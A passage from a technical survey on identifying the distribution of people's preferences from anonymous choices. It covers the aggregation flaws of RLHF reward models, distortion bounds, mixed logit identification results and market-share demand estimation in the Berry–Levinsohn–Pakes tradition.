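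The proof also needs a slightly stronger assumption than the paper states. Aouad and colleagues require people's deviations from the average reward to be symmetric for each option separately, but the proof needs the difference between two options' deviations to be symmetric. Suppose two options have the same average reward, and three equal groups deviate from it by 1 and 0, by 0 and −1, and by −1 and 1 for the first and second options respectively. The deviations are symmetric for each option, but the differences are 1, 1 and −2, and people choose the first option 53% of the time. The paper's results for weighted sums of attributes avoid this problem because they assume that the whole list of weights is symmetric.

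Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each real survey participant's answers to about 500 questions and asked how likely that person would be to prefer one chatbot response to another, for 43,834 pairs. They then fitted 2,880 weights to each simulated person and treated these as the true weights. With 200,000 simulated choices, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63 degrees for the standard fit and about 41 for the sign estimator. The standard fit ranked 12% of pairs differently from the true average weights, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that tracks which choices came from the same person and sorts people into groups.

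The simulated people were not constructed to be symmetric, so the result suggests that the method tolerates some asymmetry. The improvement may not come from handling disagreement, however. Doubling the spread of preferences relative to the average raised the standard fit's error only from 63 to 66 degrees and barely changed its gap from the sign estimator. If disagreement were the main cause of the error, we might expect a larger increase. Running both methods on a population of identical people would show how much of the difference has some other cause, such as the difficulty of estimating 2,880 weights.

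### How much average reward can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the outcome could be when symmetry can't be assumed. They assume that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same scale $\lambda$, and that each person's reward $u$ for each option lies between 0 and 1. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average reward any system could achieve divided by the average reward of the trained system, so it equals 1 when the trained system achieves that highest average.

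When each person makes a single comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't reveal the best option. Suppose $\lambda = 5$ and 2.5% of people value option $a$ at 1 and every other option at 0, while the rest value $a$ at 0 and every other option at 0.01. Every comparison splits 50–50, so no method can pick out $a$, even though its average reward is 0.025, about 2.5 times that of any other option.

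The same formula also limits the damage. For any two options $x$ and $y$ with rewards between 0 and 1, the logistic curve lies below a combination of the two rewards that contains no curve at all:

$$\sigma(\lambda[u(x)-u(y)]) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \lambda\left[\tfrac{1}{4}u(x) - \ell\,u(y)\right], \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\lambda) - \frac{1}{2}}{\lambda}$$

Averaging over people replaces each reward with its average. If $x$ wins at least half its comparisons with $y$, the left side is then at least zero, so $y$'s average reward is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times $x$'s, which is the expression above.

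A method called Nash learning from human feedback makes direct use of this. It looks for a system whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other permitted system, including the one with the highest average reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that it always achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a limit on how far the system may move from its starting point. The standard fit has a weaker guarantee even without such a limit:

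| $\lambda$ | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for the standard fit, with no limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large $\lambda$, the standard fit's true worst case is between about $\lambda$ and about $\lambda^2/4$, the upper bound in the table.

When training can move the system only a limited distance from its starting point, the standard fit's worst case gets exponentially worse as $\lambda$ grows. Gölz and colleagues' construction has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. With $\lambda = 10$, suppose nearly everyone values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, but one person in 5,000 values $b$ at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$, but $b$ wins slightly more often because of its few supporters. If most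 comparisons involve $c$, the model therefore scores $b$ above $a$. If the starting system also hardly ever produces $c$, and training cannot change that, training will shift the system from $a$ to $b$, whose average reward is 500 times lower.

This example is extreme because $b$ scores above $a$ only if the dataset contains $c$ more than 20,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$, although the starting model almost never writes $c$. Developers often sample the responses for comparison from the model they are about to train, which avoids this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the standard fit can be when responses in the dataset have the same distribution as those of the starting model.

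The ratios also depend on where the reward scale puts zero. In the 2.5% example, the loss is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding 1 to everyone's rewards would reduce the ratio to almost 1 without changing any choice. But the loss can be substantial in absolute terms. With $\lambda = 5$, if about 42% of people value $a$ above $b$ by 1 and the rest value $b$ above $a$ by 0.35, the comparison still splits 50–50, and choosing $b$ instead of $a$ lowers the average reward by 0.21.

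Similar results apply to websites that rank language models. LM Arena's leaderboard fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to all its users' votes, so the top-ranked model may not have the highest average reward. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss can be unbounded for a fixed $\lambda$ when the two members of a pair are not drawn independently. This concerns them because the site showed new and highly ranked models more often.

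### A defence of standard practice

Critics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure of training a reward model and then a language model, also object that it violates basic principles of voting. One such principle is that an option should rank first if it beats every other option by majority vote. The standard fit violates this in Shirali and colleagues' three-response example, where the second response beats both others but ranks below the first under equal sampling. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) reports that when rewards are weighted sums of attributes, the fit can fail to rank an option above one that everyone likes less.

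Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the procedure works well in practice despite these failures because developers usually collect only one label for each pair of responses, as labelling is expensive. Every observed share is then 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda count is the number of comparisons it won. A response that won all its comparisons must have more wins than any other, so the fit ranks it first. If the labels are consistent with a single ranking, the fit recovers the whole ranking.

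The theorem is correct, but when each pair is labeled only once, the majority it refers to is a single person's choice. In the three-response example, suppose a different person, chosen at random, labels each of the three pairs. The first response wins both its comparisons 29% of the time, the second 26%, and the third 20%. In the remaining 25%, each response wins once. The fit satisfies the theorem every time, yet it ranks the second response highest less often than the first, even though the second beats both others in the population.

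The theorem treats each prompt separately, but a reward model is a neural network that applies what it learns from one prompt to similar ones. If thousands of prompts offer a similar choice between the same three kinds of response, and each pair is labeled once per prompt, the network gets thousands of labels for each pair of kinds. The observed shares are then fractions again, rather than 0 or 1, and a network that scores responses by kind will follow the Borda count and rank the first kind highest.

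Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority principles "largely incidental", because it depends on the cost of labels. They propose that developers who can afford several labels for each pair replace those labels with a single majority verdict before fitting the model. The model then ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. With enough labels, this would put the second response first in the three-response example, and that response also has the highest average reward. But a majority vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so this method would still choose the medium summary over the two with higher average rewards, and A over B in the 70–30 population.

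## Recovering the spread of preferences from one choice per person

An analyst can use anonymous choices to recover the average reward, and sometimes the whole distribution of preferences, if she knows how each person's reward depends on the options' attributes. She can then vary the difference between two options and measure how the share of people choosing each one changes.

### Varying the difference between two options

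In the 70–30 population, A got 52.6% of the choices even though B had the higher average reward. Suppose that A and B are chatbot answers that differ only in detail, and that A has one more unit of it. Then 70% of people have a preference weight of +1 on detail and 30% have a weight of −3. If a developer can write pairs of answers that differ by any amount $x$, the share of people who choose the more detailed answer is

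$$s(x) = 0.7\,\sigma(x) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3x)$$

The last column of the table shows the average weight an analyst would infer by assuming that the share changes linearly from 50%, with a slope equal to a quarter of the average weight. The true average weight is −0.2.

| Difference in detail, $x$ | Share choosing the more detailed answer | Inferred average weight, $4(s-\frac12)/x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.5% | −0.19 |
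| 0.5 | 49.0% | −0.08 |
| 1 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 61.7% | 0.23 |

The inferred weight has the wrong sign for large differences but approaches the truth as the difference shrinks. To see why, let $w$ be a person's weight and differentiate the share with respect to $x$:

$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(wx)], \qquad s'(x) = \mathbb{E}[w\,\sigma'(wx)], \qquad s'(0) = \tfrac{1}{4}\mathbb{E}[w]$$

The last step uses $\sigma'(0) = \frac14$. In this population the slope at zero is −0.05, a quarter of the mean weight of −0.2. When two answers are almost identical, everyone's choice is close to a coin toss, so nobody is on the flat part of the logistic curve. A person with a weight of −3 therefore moves the share three times as far as a person with a weight of 1.

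This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that pooled comparisons cannot in general rank options by average reward, because in that proof each person could assign any reward to any option. Here, each person's reward gap is proportional to $x$, so their choices when $x$ is small provide information about their reward gap when $x$ is large. The calculation also assumes that the noise is logistic with the same scale for everyone, that the developer can make $x$ as small as they like, and that people with different tastes are equally likely to see each pair.

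Proportionality is the least secure of these assumptions. If the 30% did not mind small amounts of extra detail but hated large amounts, the slope at zero would be positive, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that A has the higher average reward.

### How many choices the average requires

Small differences reveal the average weight but produce shares that are hard to distinguish from 50%. At $x = 0.1$, the share is only 0.48 percentage points below half. The sampling error in a share near one half is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ choices, so roughly 41,000 choices are needed for the shortfall to be about twice the sampling error. That many choices would suggest that the average weight is negative, but would give only a rough estimate of its size.

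With a larger difference $x$, the analyst needs fewer choices but gets a more biased answer. The bias comes from the curvature of the logistic function and is roughly proportional to $x^2$, while the random error in the weight inferred from $n$ choices is about $2/(x\sqrt{n})$. To halve both, the analyst has to reduce $x$ by a factor of about 1.4 and collect eight times as many choices.

A few people with extreme preferences can make the task impractical. Suppose that 99.9% of people have a weight of 1 and the other 0.1% have a weight of −2,000, so the average is about −1. The share falls below half only when the answers differ by less than 0.002 units, and never by more than about 0.013 percentage points. Detecting even the largest gap would take about 54 million choices. Unlimited data would still reveal the average, but no fixed number of choices is enough for every population unless the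 analyst can bound people's weights.

### Opposite preferences cancel

Comparisons of two answers identify the average weight but can miss much of the variation around it. Let $p(b)$ be the fraction of people with a weight of $b$. A person with a weight of $-b$ chooses the more detailed answer with probability $1 - \sigma(bx)$, so we can write the share as

$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sum_{b>0}\big[p(b) - p(-b)\big]\big[\sigma(bx) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big]$$

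Preferences affect the share only through $p(b) - p(-b)$, the proportion of people with weight $b$ minus the proportion with weight $-b$. Each value of $b$ contributes a curve of a different shape, so observing the share at different values of $x$ determines all of these differences. But replacing indifferent people with equal numbers of people at $b$ and $-b$ leaves the share unchanged at every $x$.

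For example, suppose that 40% of people put a weight of 2 on detail and the rest are indifferent to it. In another population, 70% have a weight of 2 and 30% have a weight of −2. In both populations, the share of people at 2 exceeds the share at −2 by 40 percentage points, so both split the same way on every comparison. The average weight is also 0.8 in both. But making all answers more detailed would bother 30% of people in the second population and nobody in the first.

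The comparisons determine the whole distribution for the 70–30 population with weights of +1 and −3. The data show an excess of 70% at +1 and an excess of 30% at −3. These add up to the whole population, so nobody is left to form a cancelling pair.

### Preventing the cancellation

If everyone's weight on an attribute has the same sign, the excess at each weight is the fraction of people with that weight. Cost is the usual example, since hardly anyone prefers to pay more for the same thing. One such attribute is enough even when people disagree about all the others, because one person's choices cancel another's only if their weights are opposite on every attribute, including cost.

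Ichimura and Thompson (1998), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a binary choice model with random coefficients*, prove a result of this kind without assuming that the noise is logistic. They treat a person's random term as one more entry in her list of weights. Since the scale of the list doesn't affect her choices, each list can be drawn as a point on a sphere, with opposite preferences at opposite points. If everyone's points lie in one half of the sphere, the choices identify the distribution. The analyst doesn't have to know in advance which half it is, because the theorem rules out every rival distribution on the sphere, including those that extend into the other half.

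Their result is among those that rely on an attribute with a very wide range of values, according to Allen and Rehbeck (2020) in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*. Prices may not vary enough, since they cannot be negative and rarely vary by orders of magnitude.

A fixed reference option can also prevent the cancellation. Earlier, a population divided over formality, with weights of +2 and −2, looked the same as an indifferent one. Suppose that people instead choose between an answer and a refusal to answer, and that everyone values an answer of neutral formality above the refusal by 1. In the indifferent population, 73% choose the answer however formal it is. In the divided population, making the answer one unit more formal reduces its share to

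$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(1+2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(1-2) \approx 61\%$$

This works because nobody dislikes having an answer. If the people with a weight of −2 on formality also preferred the refusal to a neutral answer by 1, the two halves of the population would cancel out again and every comparison would split 50–50. Larger menus can separate the two populations without such a shared preference, as the menu of three answers did earlier.

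### When choices identify the whole distribution

*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves that anonymous choices can determine the whole distribution of weights in a mixed logit model, with no assumption about its shape. The proof assumes that the menu includes a reference option and that the noise is logistic and independent of people's weights. It also assumes that the weights are independent of the attributes on offer and lie within some finite range. The attributes need to vary continuously only within a small region.

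A power series helps to explain how this is possible. If everyone values a neutral answer above the reference option by $c$, the share who choose an answer with attribute $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(c + wx)] = \sigma(c) + \sigma'(c)\,\mathbb{E}[w]\,x + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(c)\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,x^2 + \dots$$

The slope of the curve at zero gives the average weight, its curvature there gives the average squared weight and so the variance, and higher derivatives give the averages of higher powers. When the weights have a finite range, these averages determine their distribution. In an ordinary comparison of two answers, $c$ is 0. Since $\sigma''$ and all higher even derivatives of the logistic function are zero there, such comparisons cannot be used to recover the variance.

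Requiring a finite range excludes the normal and lognormal distributions, which economists assume most often. Iaria and Wang (2024) point this out in *Real Analytic Discrete Choice Models of Demand*, and note that Fox and colleagues also rule out interactions between attributes, such as the product of detail and formality. The second restriction is awkward because McFadden and Kenneth Train relied on interactions to prove their well-known theorem that mixed logit can approximate almost any random utility model.

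Iaria and Wang remove both restrictions for an analyst who can vary a component of reward that everyone values equally. Suppose that one answer has a unit more detail than another, and that the developer pays people an amount worth $\delta$ to all of them if they choose it. The share who do so is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta + w)] = P(\varepsilon - w < \delta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is logistic noise. As the payment varies, the shares trace out the distribution of $\varepsilon - w$, which is the distribution of weights reversed and blurred by the noise. If the analyst knows the distribution of the noise, she can in principle remove the blur. The attribute itself doesn't have to vary at all in this example.

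Allen and Rehbeck drop the assumption that the analyst knows the distribution of the noise. They assume that the noise is independent of the weights and that each attribute affects the reward of only one option. With one further assumption about independence and scale, they recover the averages of the weights and of their powers. For instance, if all travellers had the same weight on cost, varying the fare alone would reveal the shape of the noise distribution, and the analyst could use it to interpret how travellers respond to journey times. If these averages determine the distribution of the weights, as they do for a normal distribution, the analyst can recover the whole distribution.

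### Identifiable but hard to estimate

Very different distributions can produce almost the same shares, even when nobody's preferences cancel. Suppose that in one population, half the people have a weight of 0.5 on detail and half have a weight of 1.5. In another, 76% have a weight of about 1.32 and 24% are indifferent to detail. The average weight is 1 in both. For any difference in detail of up to one unit, the two populations' shares differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points. It would take about 700,000 choices to tell the populations apart, and an analyst with fewer could not tell whether about a quarter of people are indifferent or nobody is.

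Larger differences in detail help a great deal: at two units, the shares differ by 1.4 percentage points, and about 2,600 choices are enough. So although the theorem shows that variation within a small region identifies the distribution, a wide range of attribute values matters much more in practice than one would expect from that result.

The same example shows that forecasts outside the observed range can be unreliable. Iaria and Wang show that mixed logit shares are real analytic, meaning that near any point they equal the sum of their Taylor series, so their exact values on a small interval determine them everywhere. They suggest using this to forecast demand after a merger or a tax raises prices above any observed level. But in this example, the shares at two units depend on differences at one unit that most datasets are too small to detect. Iaria and Wang also caution that their results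 may not apply to demand with sudden jumps or kinks, even though a real analytic model can approximate such demand closely.

Escanciano (2016), in *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information*, shows that the difficulty is general. He calls a quantity irregularly identified if unlimited data would determine it but the data have zero Fisher information about it. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with the quantity. When it is zero, the error of a regular estimator (roughly, one whose behaviour is stable under small changes in the population) cannot shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the mixed logit model, the fraction of people whose weight is below a given value is irregularly identified, and so are quantiles such as the median weight.

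His argument depends on how smoothly choice probabilities change from person to person. For example, the fraction of people with a weight below 1 can't be estimated at the usual rate. Escanciano proves that this would require assigning a score to each choice from each menu so that a person's expected score is 1 if her weight is below 1 and 0 otherwise. The average score in the data would then estimate the fraction. No such scores exist, because a person's expected score is a weighted sum of her choice probabilities, which change smoothly with her weight, so it can't jump from 1 to 0.

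The same reasoning applies to the average weight if the analyst assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. A person's expected score would have to equal her weight, but it levels off at very large weights because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so this mismatch also rules out an exact match over any range of ordinary weights. The slope method therefore needs eight times as much data to halve its error partly because the problem itself is hard, although a better method could need less.

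Escanciano expects estimates of irregularly identified quantities to be unstable, and recommends methods that adapt to the unknown rate at which the error shrinks.

### How much a normal distribution assumes

In most applied work, researchers choose a family of distributions and estimate a few parameters. Suppose the weight on detail is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The slope at zero still determines the mean. When two answers differ enormously in detail, nearly everyone chooses according to the sign of their weight, so the share choosing the more detailed answer approaches the fraction of people with a positive weight. This fraction is $\Phi(\mu/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With a mean of 1, the share levels off at 84% if the standard deviation is 1 and at 69% if it is 2. Comparisons of two answers therefore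 identify the spread if we assume the weight is normally distributed, but not without that assumption.

The second case, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, shows how much the assumption contributes. The normal model implies that 31% of people dislike detail. But we can pair each of them with a person who likes detail equally strongly and replace both with indifferent people. Then 38% like detail, 62% are indifferent and nobody dislikes it, yet the shares in every comparison stay the same. Without assuming a normal distribution, the comparisons are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 31% of people disliking detail. The standard deviation could be as low as 1.5, and it has no upper limit, because we could replace some of the indifferent people with pairs who like and dislike detail equally strongly, however strong those preferences are.

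Data of this kind are least informative about the spread of preferences when opinion is evenly divided. If the mean is zero, the standard deviation can't be recovered even by assuming a normal distribution. Every comparison splits 50–50 whether the standard deviation is 0.1 or 10, because a normal distribution with mean zero has as many people at any weight as at its opposite. A mean close to zero is nearly as bad. With a mean of 0.1, the share levels off at 54% for a standard deviation of 1 and 52% for a standard deviation of 2, compared with 84% and 69% when the mean was 1.

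## Recovering preferences from market shares

The previous section's methods work best when an analyst can vary the options and knows every attribute that people respond to. Economists who study sales usually have neither advantage. They see the share of people in each city or year who bought each product, but firms set the prices, and both firms and customers know things about the products that do not appear in the data.

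### From shares to mean rewards

Suppose 50% of the shoppers in a city buy one brand of yogurt, 30% buy another and 20% buy neither. If all shoppers have the same rewards apart from logit noise, each share is proportional to the exponential of the reward. Setting the reward of buying neither to zero gives

$$\delta_j = \ln\frac{s_j}{s_0}$$

where $s_j$ is the share of brand $j$, $s_0$ is the share who buy neither, and $\delta_j$ is the brand's mean reward across shoppers. The first brand's mean reward is ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, and the second's is ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. Bonnet, Galichon and colleagues (2021), in *Yogurts Choose Consumers?*, trace this use of aggregate shares back to work by Joseph Berkson in 1955.

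These levels depend on whom the analyst counts as a potential buyer. If she counted twice as many people, the shares would be 25%, 15% and 60%, and the mean rewards would fall to −0.88 and −1.39. The gap between the brands would stay at 0.51.

### Quality that the analyst cannot see

To learn how much people dislike paying, the analyst can compare mean rewards across cities with different prices. Suppose the true mean reward of a yogurt is

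$$\delta = 3 - p + \xi$$

where $p$ is its price in pounds and $\xi$ is hidden quality, meaning anything that shoppers respond to but the data omit. Here it is a prominent display in the shop, which is worth 0.8. Shops that display the yogurt prominently also charge £1 more for it. Four cities sell no other brand:

| Distance from the dairy | Prominent display | Price | Share who buy | Mean reward |
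|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | No | £2.00 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Near | Yes | £3.00 | 69% | 0.8 |
| Far | No | £2.40 | 65% | 0.6 |
| Far | Yes | £3.40 | 60% | 0.4 |

A straight line fitted to the prices and mean rewards has a slope of −0.31 per pound, but the true price weight is −1. The analyst underestimates how much shoppers dislike high prices because the expensive yogurts also have better displays. Adding more cities of the same kind would not correct this error.

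An instrument is a variable that changes the price but is unrelated to hidden quality. Distance from the dairy is one here, because transport adds 40 pence to the price and the distant cities have prominent displays just as often as the near ones. The average price is £2.50 in the near cities and £2.90 in the distant ones, while the average mean reward is 0.9 and 0.5. Dividing one difference by the other gives the correct weight:

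$$\frac{0.5 - 0.9}{2.90 - 2.50} = -1$$

If distant shops had slightly better displays that raised hidden quality by 0.2 on average, the same calculation would give −0.5. With only one instrument, we couldn't detect this mistake from the sales data. The same difference in hidden quality causes a larger error when the instrument barely moves the price. If transport added only 4 pence, a difference of 0.02 would halve the estimate.

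### Letting preferences vary

The formula for mean rewards assumes that shoppers differ only in their noise, which leads to implausible predictions about what people buy instead when a product gets worse. *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) gives the example of an expensive Mercedes and a cheap Yugo with equal market shares. The plain logit model predicts that if the price of a BMW rises, the two cars will gain the same number of buyers. We would expect most of those buyers to choose the Mercedes, because people considering a BMW tend to like that kind of car.

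Directly estimating how each car's sales respond to every car's price would require 10,000 numbers for 100 cars. Berry and colleagues instead let preference weights vary across people and add up everyone's choices to get the market shares. This takes far fewer parameters, but the analyst must estimate how much the weights vary.

The shares in one market cannot tell her. Suppose the BMW, the Mercedes and the Yugo each get 20% of potential buyers and the other 40% buy nothing. One explanation is that everyone has the same tastes and each car has a mean reward of −0.69. Another is that half the people add 2 to the reward of the two luxury cars and half subtract 2, with mean rewards of −1.20 for the luxury cars and −0.69 for the Yugo. Both explanations fit the shares exactly. They differ once the BMW is unavailable:

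| Choice without the BMW | Everyone has the same tastes | People differ over luxury |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 25% | 31% |
| Yugo | 25% | 23% |
| No car | 50% | 46% |

In the divided population, most people who would have bought the BMW like luxury, so many of them choose the Mercedes.

But if the second market is a different city, hidden quality may differ there too. An analyst who believed everyone had the same tastes could explain the Mercedes's 31% by supposing its hidden quality was 0.31 higher in that city. Lu and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Estimating Discrete Choice Demand Models with Sparse Market–Product Shocks* that each market adds one independent share for each product but also one unknown hidden quality, so there are never enough equations to determine the preference parameters as well.

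The analyst therefore needs an assumption about hidden quality. If the hidden quality of a Mercedes is unrelated to whether a BMW is present, the two explanations make different predictions across many cities. The first requires the Mercedes to be better, by coincidence, by an average of 0.31 wherever the BMW is missing, while the second does not.

Berry and colleagues combine this reasoning with instruments for price. The procedure has four steps:

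1. Guess how widely each preference weight varies across people.
2. Simulate many people with that spread, and find the mean rewards at which the simulated shares equal the observed ones in every market.
3. Use instruments to estimate how the mean rewards depend on price and the other observed attributes. Whatever these don't explain is the hidden quality implied by the guess.
4. Measure how strongly the implied hidden quality is related to the instruments, and revise the guess to make the relationship as weak as possible.

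In the second step, the analyst can start from any mean rewards and repeatedly apply the update

$$\delta_j^{\text{new}} = \delta_j^{\text{old}} + \ln s_j - \ln \hat s_j(\delta^{\text{old}})$$

where $\hat s_j$ is the simulated share. The update raises the reward of a product that sells too little in the simulation and lowers the reward of one that sells too much. Bonnet and colleagues credit Steven Berry's 1994 paper with showing that, under continuity conditions, exactly one set of mean rewards reproduces the shares. With no spread at all, the answer is the logarithmic formula from the yogurt example.

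Berry and colleagues use the cars' observed attributes as instruments. The attributes of rival cars help to estimate the price weight, because a car with close rivals usually has a smaller markup. They also change what else people can buy, as the presence of the BMW did. Berry and colleagues must assume that observed attributes are unrelated to hidden quality, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It would fail if manufacturers gave their best-looking cars the best engines.

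### How much depends on the instruments

Lu and Shimizu applied a simplified version of this method to American car sales with six sets of instruments. The estimated mean price weight ranged from −1.22 to −0.21. A 1% price rise would reduce the average car's sales by 4.4% under the first estimate, but by only 0.8% under the second. The second figure is implausible because a manufacturer that lost so few sales could raise its profits by charging more. The corresponding price weight was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Four of the six sets gave an estimated spread of zero, which implies that everybody has the same price weight.

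Instead of using instruments, Lu and Shimizu assume that most products in a market have the same hidden quality. They prove that the shares then identify the preferences and the exceptions, if fewer than half the products are exceptions. In supermarket data on yogurt, they left out the promotion records and found that the estimated exceptions recovered the omitted activity. The assumption suits weekly yogurt sales, where only a few products are on promotion. It seems less natural for cars, since almost every model has its own styling and reputation.

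### What shares identify without a formula for preferences

So far the noise has been logistic and, in most applications, the preference weights follow a normal distribution. Berry and Haile (2014), in *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data*, ask what market shares can determine without such assumptions. They still need some structure. In the simplest version, each product has one observed attribute $x_j$ that works in exactly the same way as its hidden quality, so that only the sum $x_j + \xi_j$ affects demand. The products must also be substitutes of a kind that allows the analyst to work back from the shares to these sums:

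$$x_j + \xi_j = h_j(s_1, \dots, s_J, p_1, \dots, p_J)$$

The function $h_j$ is unknown and can take almost any shape. Its inputs include every price and every share, and all of them may depend on hidden quality, because a better product sells more and firms may charge more for it. The analyst therefore needs instruments for all these prices and shares, which number 100 in a market with 50 cars. Costs can serve as instruments for the prices, but the shares require the attributes of competing products. Berry and Haile describe a trade-off between assumptions about the form of demand and assumptions about what the instruments do not affect, so an analyst with fewer instruments has to assume more about demand.

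Recording who bought what reduces this burden. In Berry and Haile (2022), *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data*, the analyst sees one choice per person, along with characteristics such as income or distance from a shop. Everyone in the same market faces the same hidden quality, so it cannot explain differences between their choices.

Suppose that shoppers who live 1 km from a shop in Leeds buy a yogurt half the time, and so do shoppers who live 3 km from one in York. The yogurt must be better or cheaper in York by exactly enough to make up for the extra 2 km. Repeating this comparison across cities gives the combined effect of price and hidden quality in each, and instruments for price can then separate the two. The analyst no longer needs instruments for the shares, which halves the number required. *Uniformly Consistent Semi-nonparametric Demand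 Estimation with Micro-Data* (2026) builds an estimator on the same two steps, with logit noise added.

The comparison works only if some choice probability, here one half, occurs in every market among people with the right characteristics. With several products, the whole list of choice probabilities has to match, which requires at least as many personal characteristics as products. This condition is hard to meet in a study of 50 cars, but the analyst can check in the data whether it holds.

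Data on consumers' personal characteristics do not make up for having only one market. Everyone in that market faces the same prices, so the data do not show what people would choose at other prices. Berry and Haile warn that the results of existing single-market studies may require functional forms that seem merely convenient.

### From demand to the distribution of preferences

These results identify demand, meaning the share that each product would get at other prices. Demand is enough to predict how a tax or a merger would affect sales, but it doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose a manufacturer makes a car more fuel-efficient and more expensive, and its share stays at 20%. Nobody may have changed their mind, or half the buyers may have left because of the price and been replaced by as many new ones who wanted the fuel economy.

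*Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models* (Dunker, Hoderlein and Kaido, 2022) gives conditions under which market shares determine the whole distribution of preference weights. In its model, a person's reward is a weighted sum of price and attributes plus hidden quality, and the distribution of weights is assumed to be the same in every market. An analyst who knows this distribution can calculate what fraction of people would benefit from the redesigned car.

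The argument is easiest to follow with a single product and no noise. A person with weights $w$ buys a car with attributes $x$, including its price, when

$$w \cdot x + \xi > 0$$

The analyst first recovers hidden quality from the demand function. She then compares markets in which the car has the same attributes but different hidden quality. As $\xi$ rises, people with lower values of $w \cdot x$ begin to buy, so she can infer the distribution of $w \cdot x$ from how the shares change. She repeats this for many combinations of attributes and uses the resulting distributions to reconstruct the joint distribution of the weights. A CT scanner uses the same mathematics to reconstruct an image from X-rays taken at many angles.

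Hidden quality serves the same purpose here as the payment of equal value to everyone did in the previous section. It also provides the common unit for comparing people, because the model assumes that everyone values it equally. That assumption would be false if, for example, some people cared more than others about styling.

With several products, each product's share also depends on its rivals. If people have random tastes for individual products, as in the model of Berry and colleagues, the proof requires rare markets in which the rivals are so unattractive that almost nobody would choose them. Dunker and colleagues avoid this requirement in the pure characteristics model, which has no random taste for each product, by combining the demand for products across markets. That model assumes that each person values two products equally if they have the same price, attributes and hidden quality.

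Even when these conditions hold, the data provide only weak information about the distribution. Dunker and colleagues suggest that this causes or worsens the numerical instability researchers often report when estimating such models. The problem resembles the one in the previous section, where very different distributions of weights produced almost the same choices.

### When "no purchase" means different things

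All these methods treat buying nothing as a single option with a reward of zero. In a study of breakfast cereals, however, people who buy none of the listed brands eat something else, and the alternatives available may vary from place to place. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (Liao, Saito and Sandroni, 2026) shows that ignoring this variation can reverse the estimated ranking of two products, even if everyone follows the same logit model.

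In their simulations, the first of two products has a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1. "Neither" stands for one or both of two other options, and the mix can differ between three markets, which sell the first product, the second product or both. In one set of simulations, these other options have rewards of 5 and 0. To take a case from this set, suppose they are omelettes and pancakes respectively, and each market has only one of them:

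| Products on sale | Alternative | Share of first | Share of second | Share of neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | Omelettes | 4.7% | – | 95.3% |
| Second only | Pancakes | – | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Both | Omelettes | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

An analyst who fits one logit model to equal numbers of people from the three markets, with a reward of zero for "neither", will estimate that the second product is better by 2.3, when the first is actually better by 1. The error in the estimated gap is −3.3, and any error below −1 reverses the order. Across the mixes that Liao and colleagues tried with these rewards, the estimated gap was sometimes more than 3 too low and sometimes more than 2 too high. The errors were much smaller when the mix was the same in every market.

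In the table, adding the first product to a market that sells the second raises the share of people who buy neither from 27% to 94%. If the analyst treats "neither" as the same option in both markets, the data fail the test for random utility models described earlier, even though everyone's preferences are stable. Liao and colleagues prove that stable preferences restrict the shares much less when the contents of "neither" can vary.

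Treating "neither" as one option is safe if the mix of alternatives it covers doesn't depend on which products are on sale, or if every person ranks those alternatives next to each other, with none of the listed products in between. Liao and colleagues therefore advise listing an alternative separately if its appeal is very different from the others' or if it is available only in some markets. They cite a study of lobster fishing by Tess Stafford, who found that including crab-fishing sites in the outside option biased the estimates. The second condition fails there because a good crab site is better than a poor lobster site, but a poor crab site is worse than a good lobster site.

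The analyst can also compare only products sold in the same market. In the market with both products, the first outsells the second by 2.7 to 1, which corresponds to the true gap of 1. This ratio would be the same regardless of what people who bought neither product did instead. But the comparison doesn't show how many people would stop buying if both prices rose. It can also go wrong when tastes differ, because the alternative to buying either product may mainly attract people who would otherwise have bought the first.

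## Linking several choices to the same person

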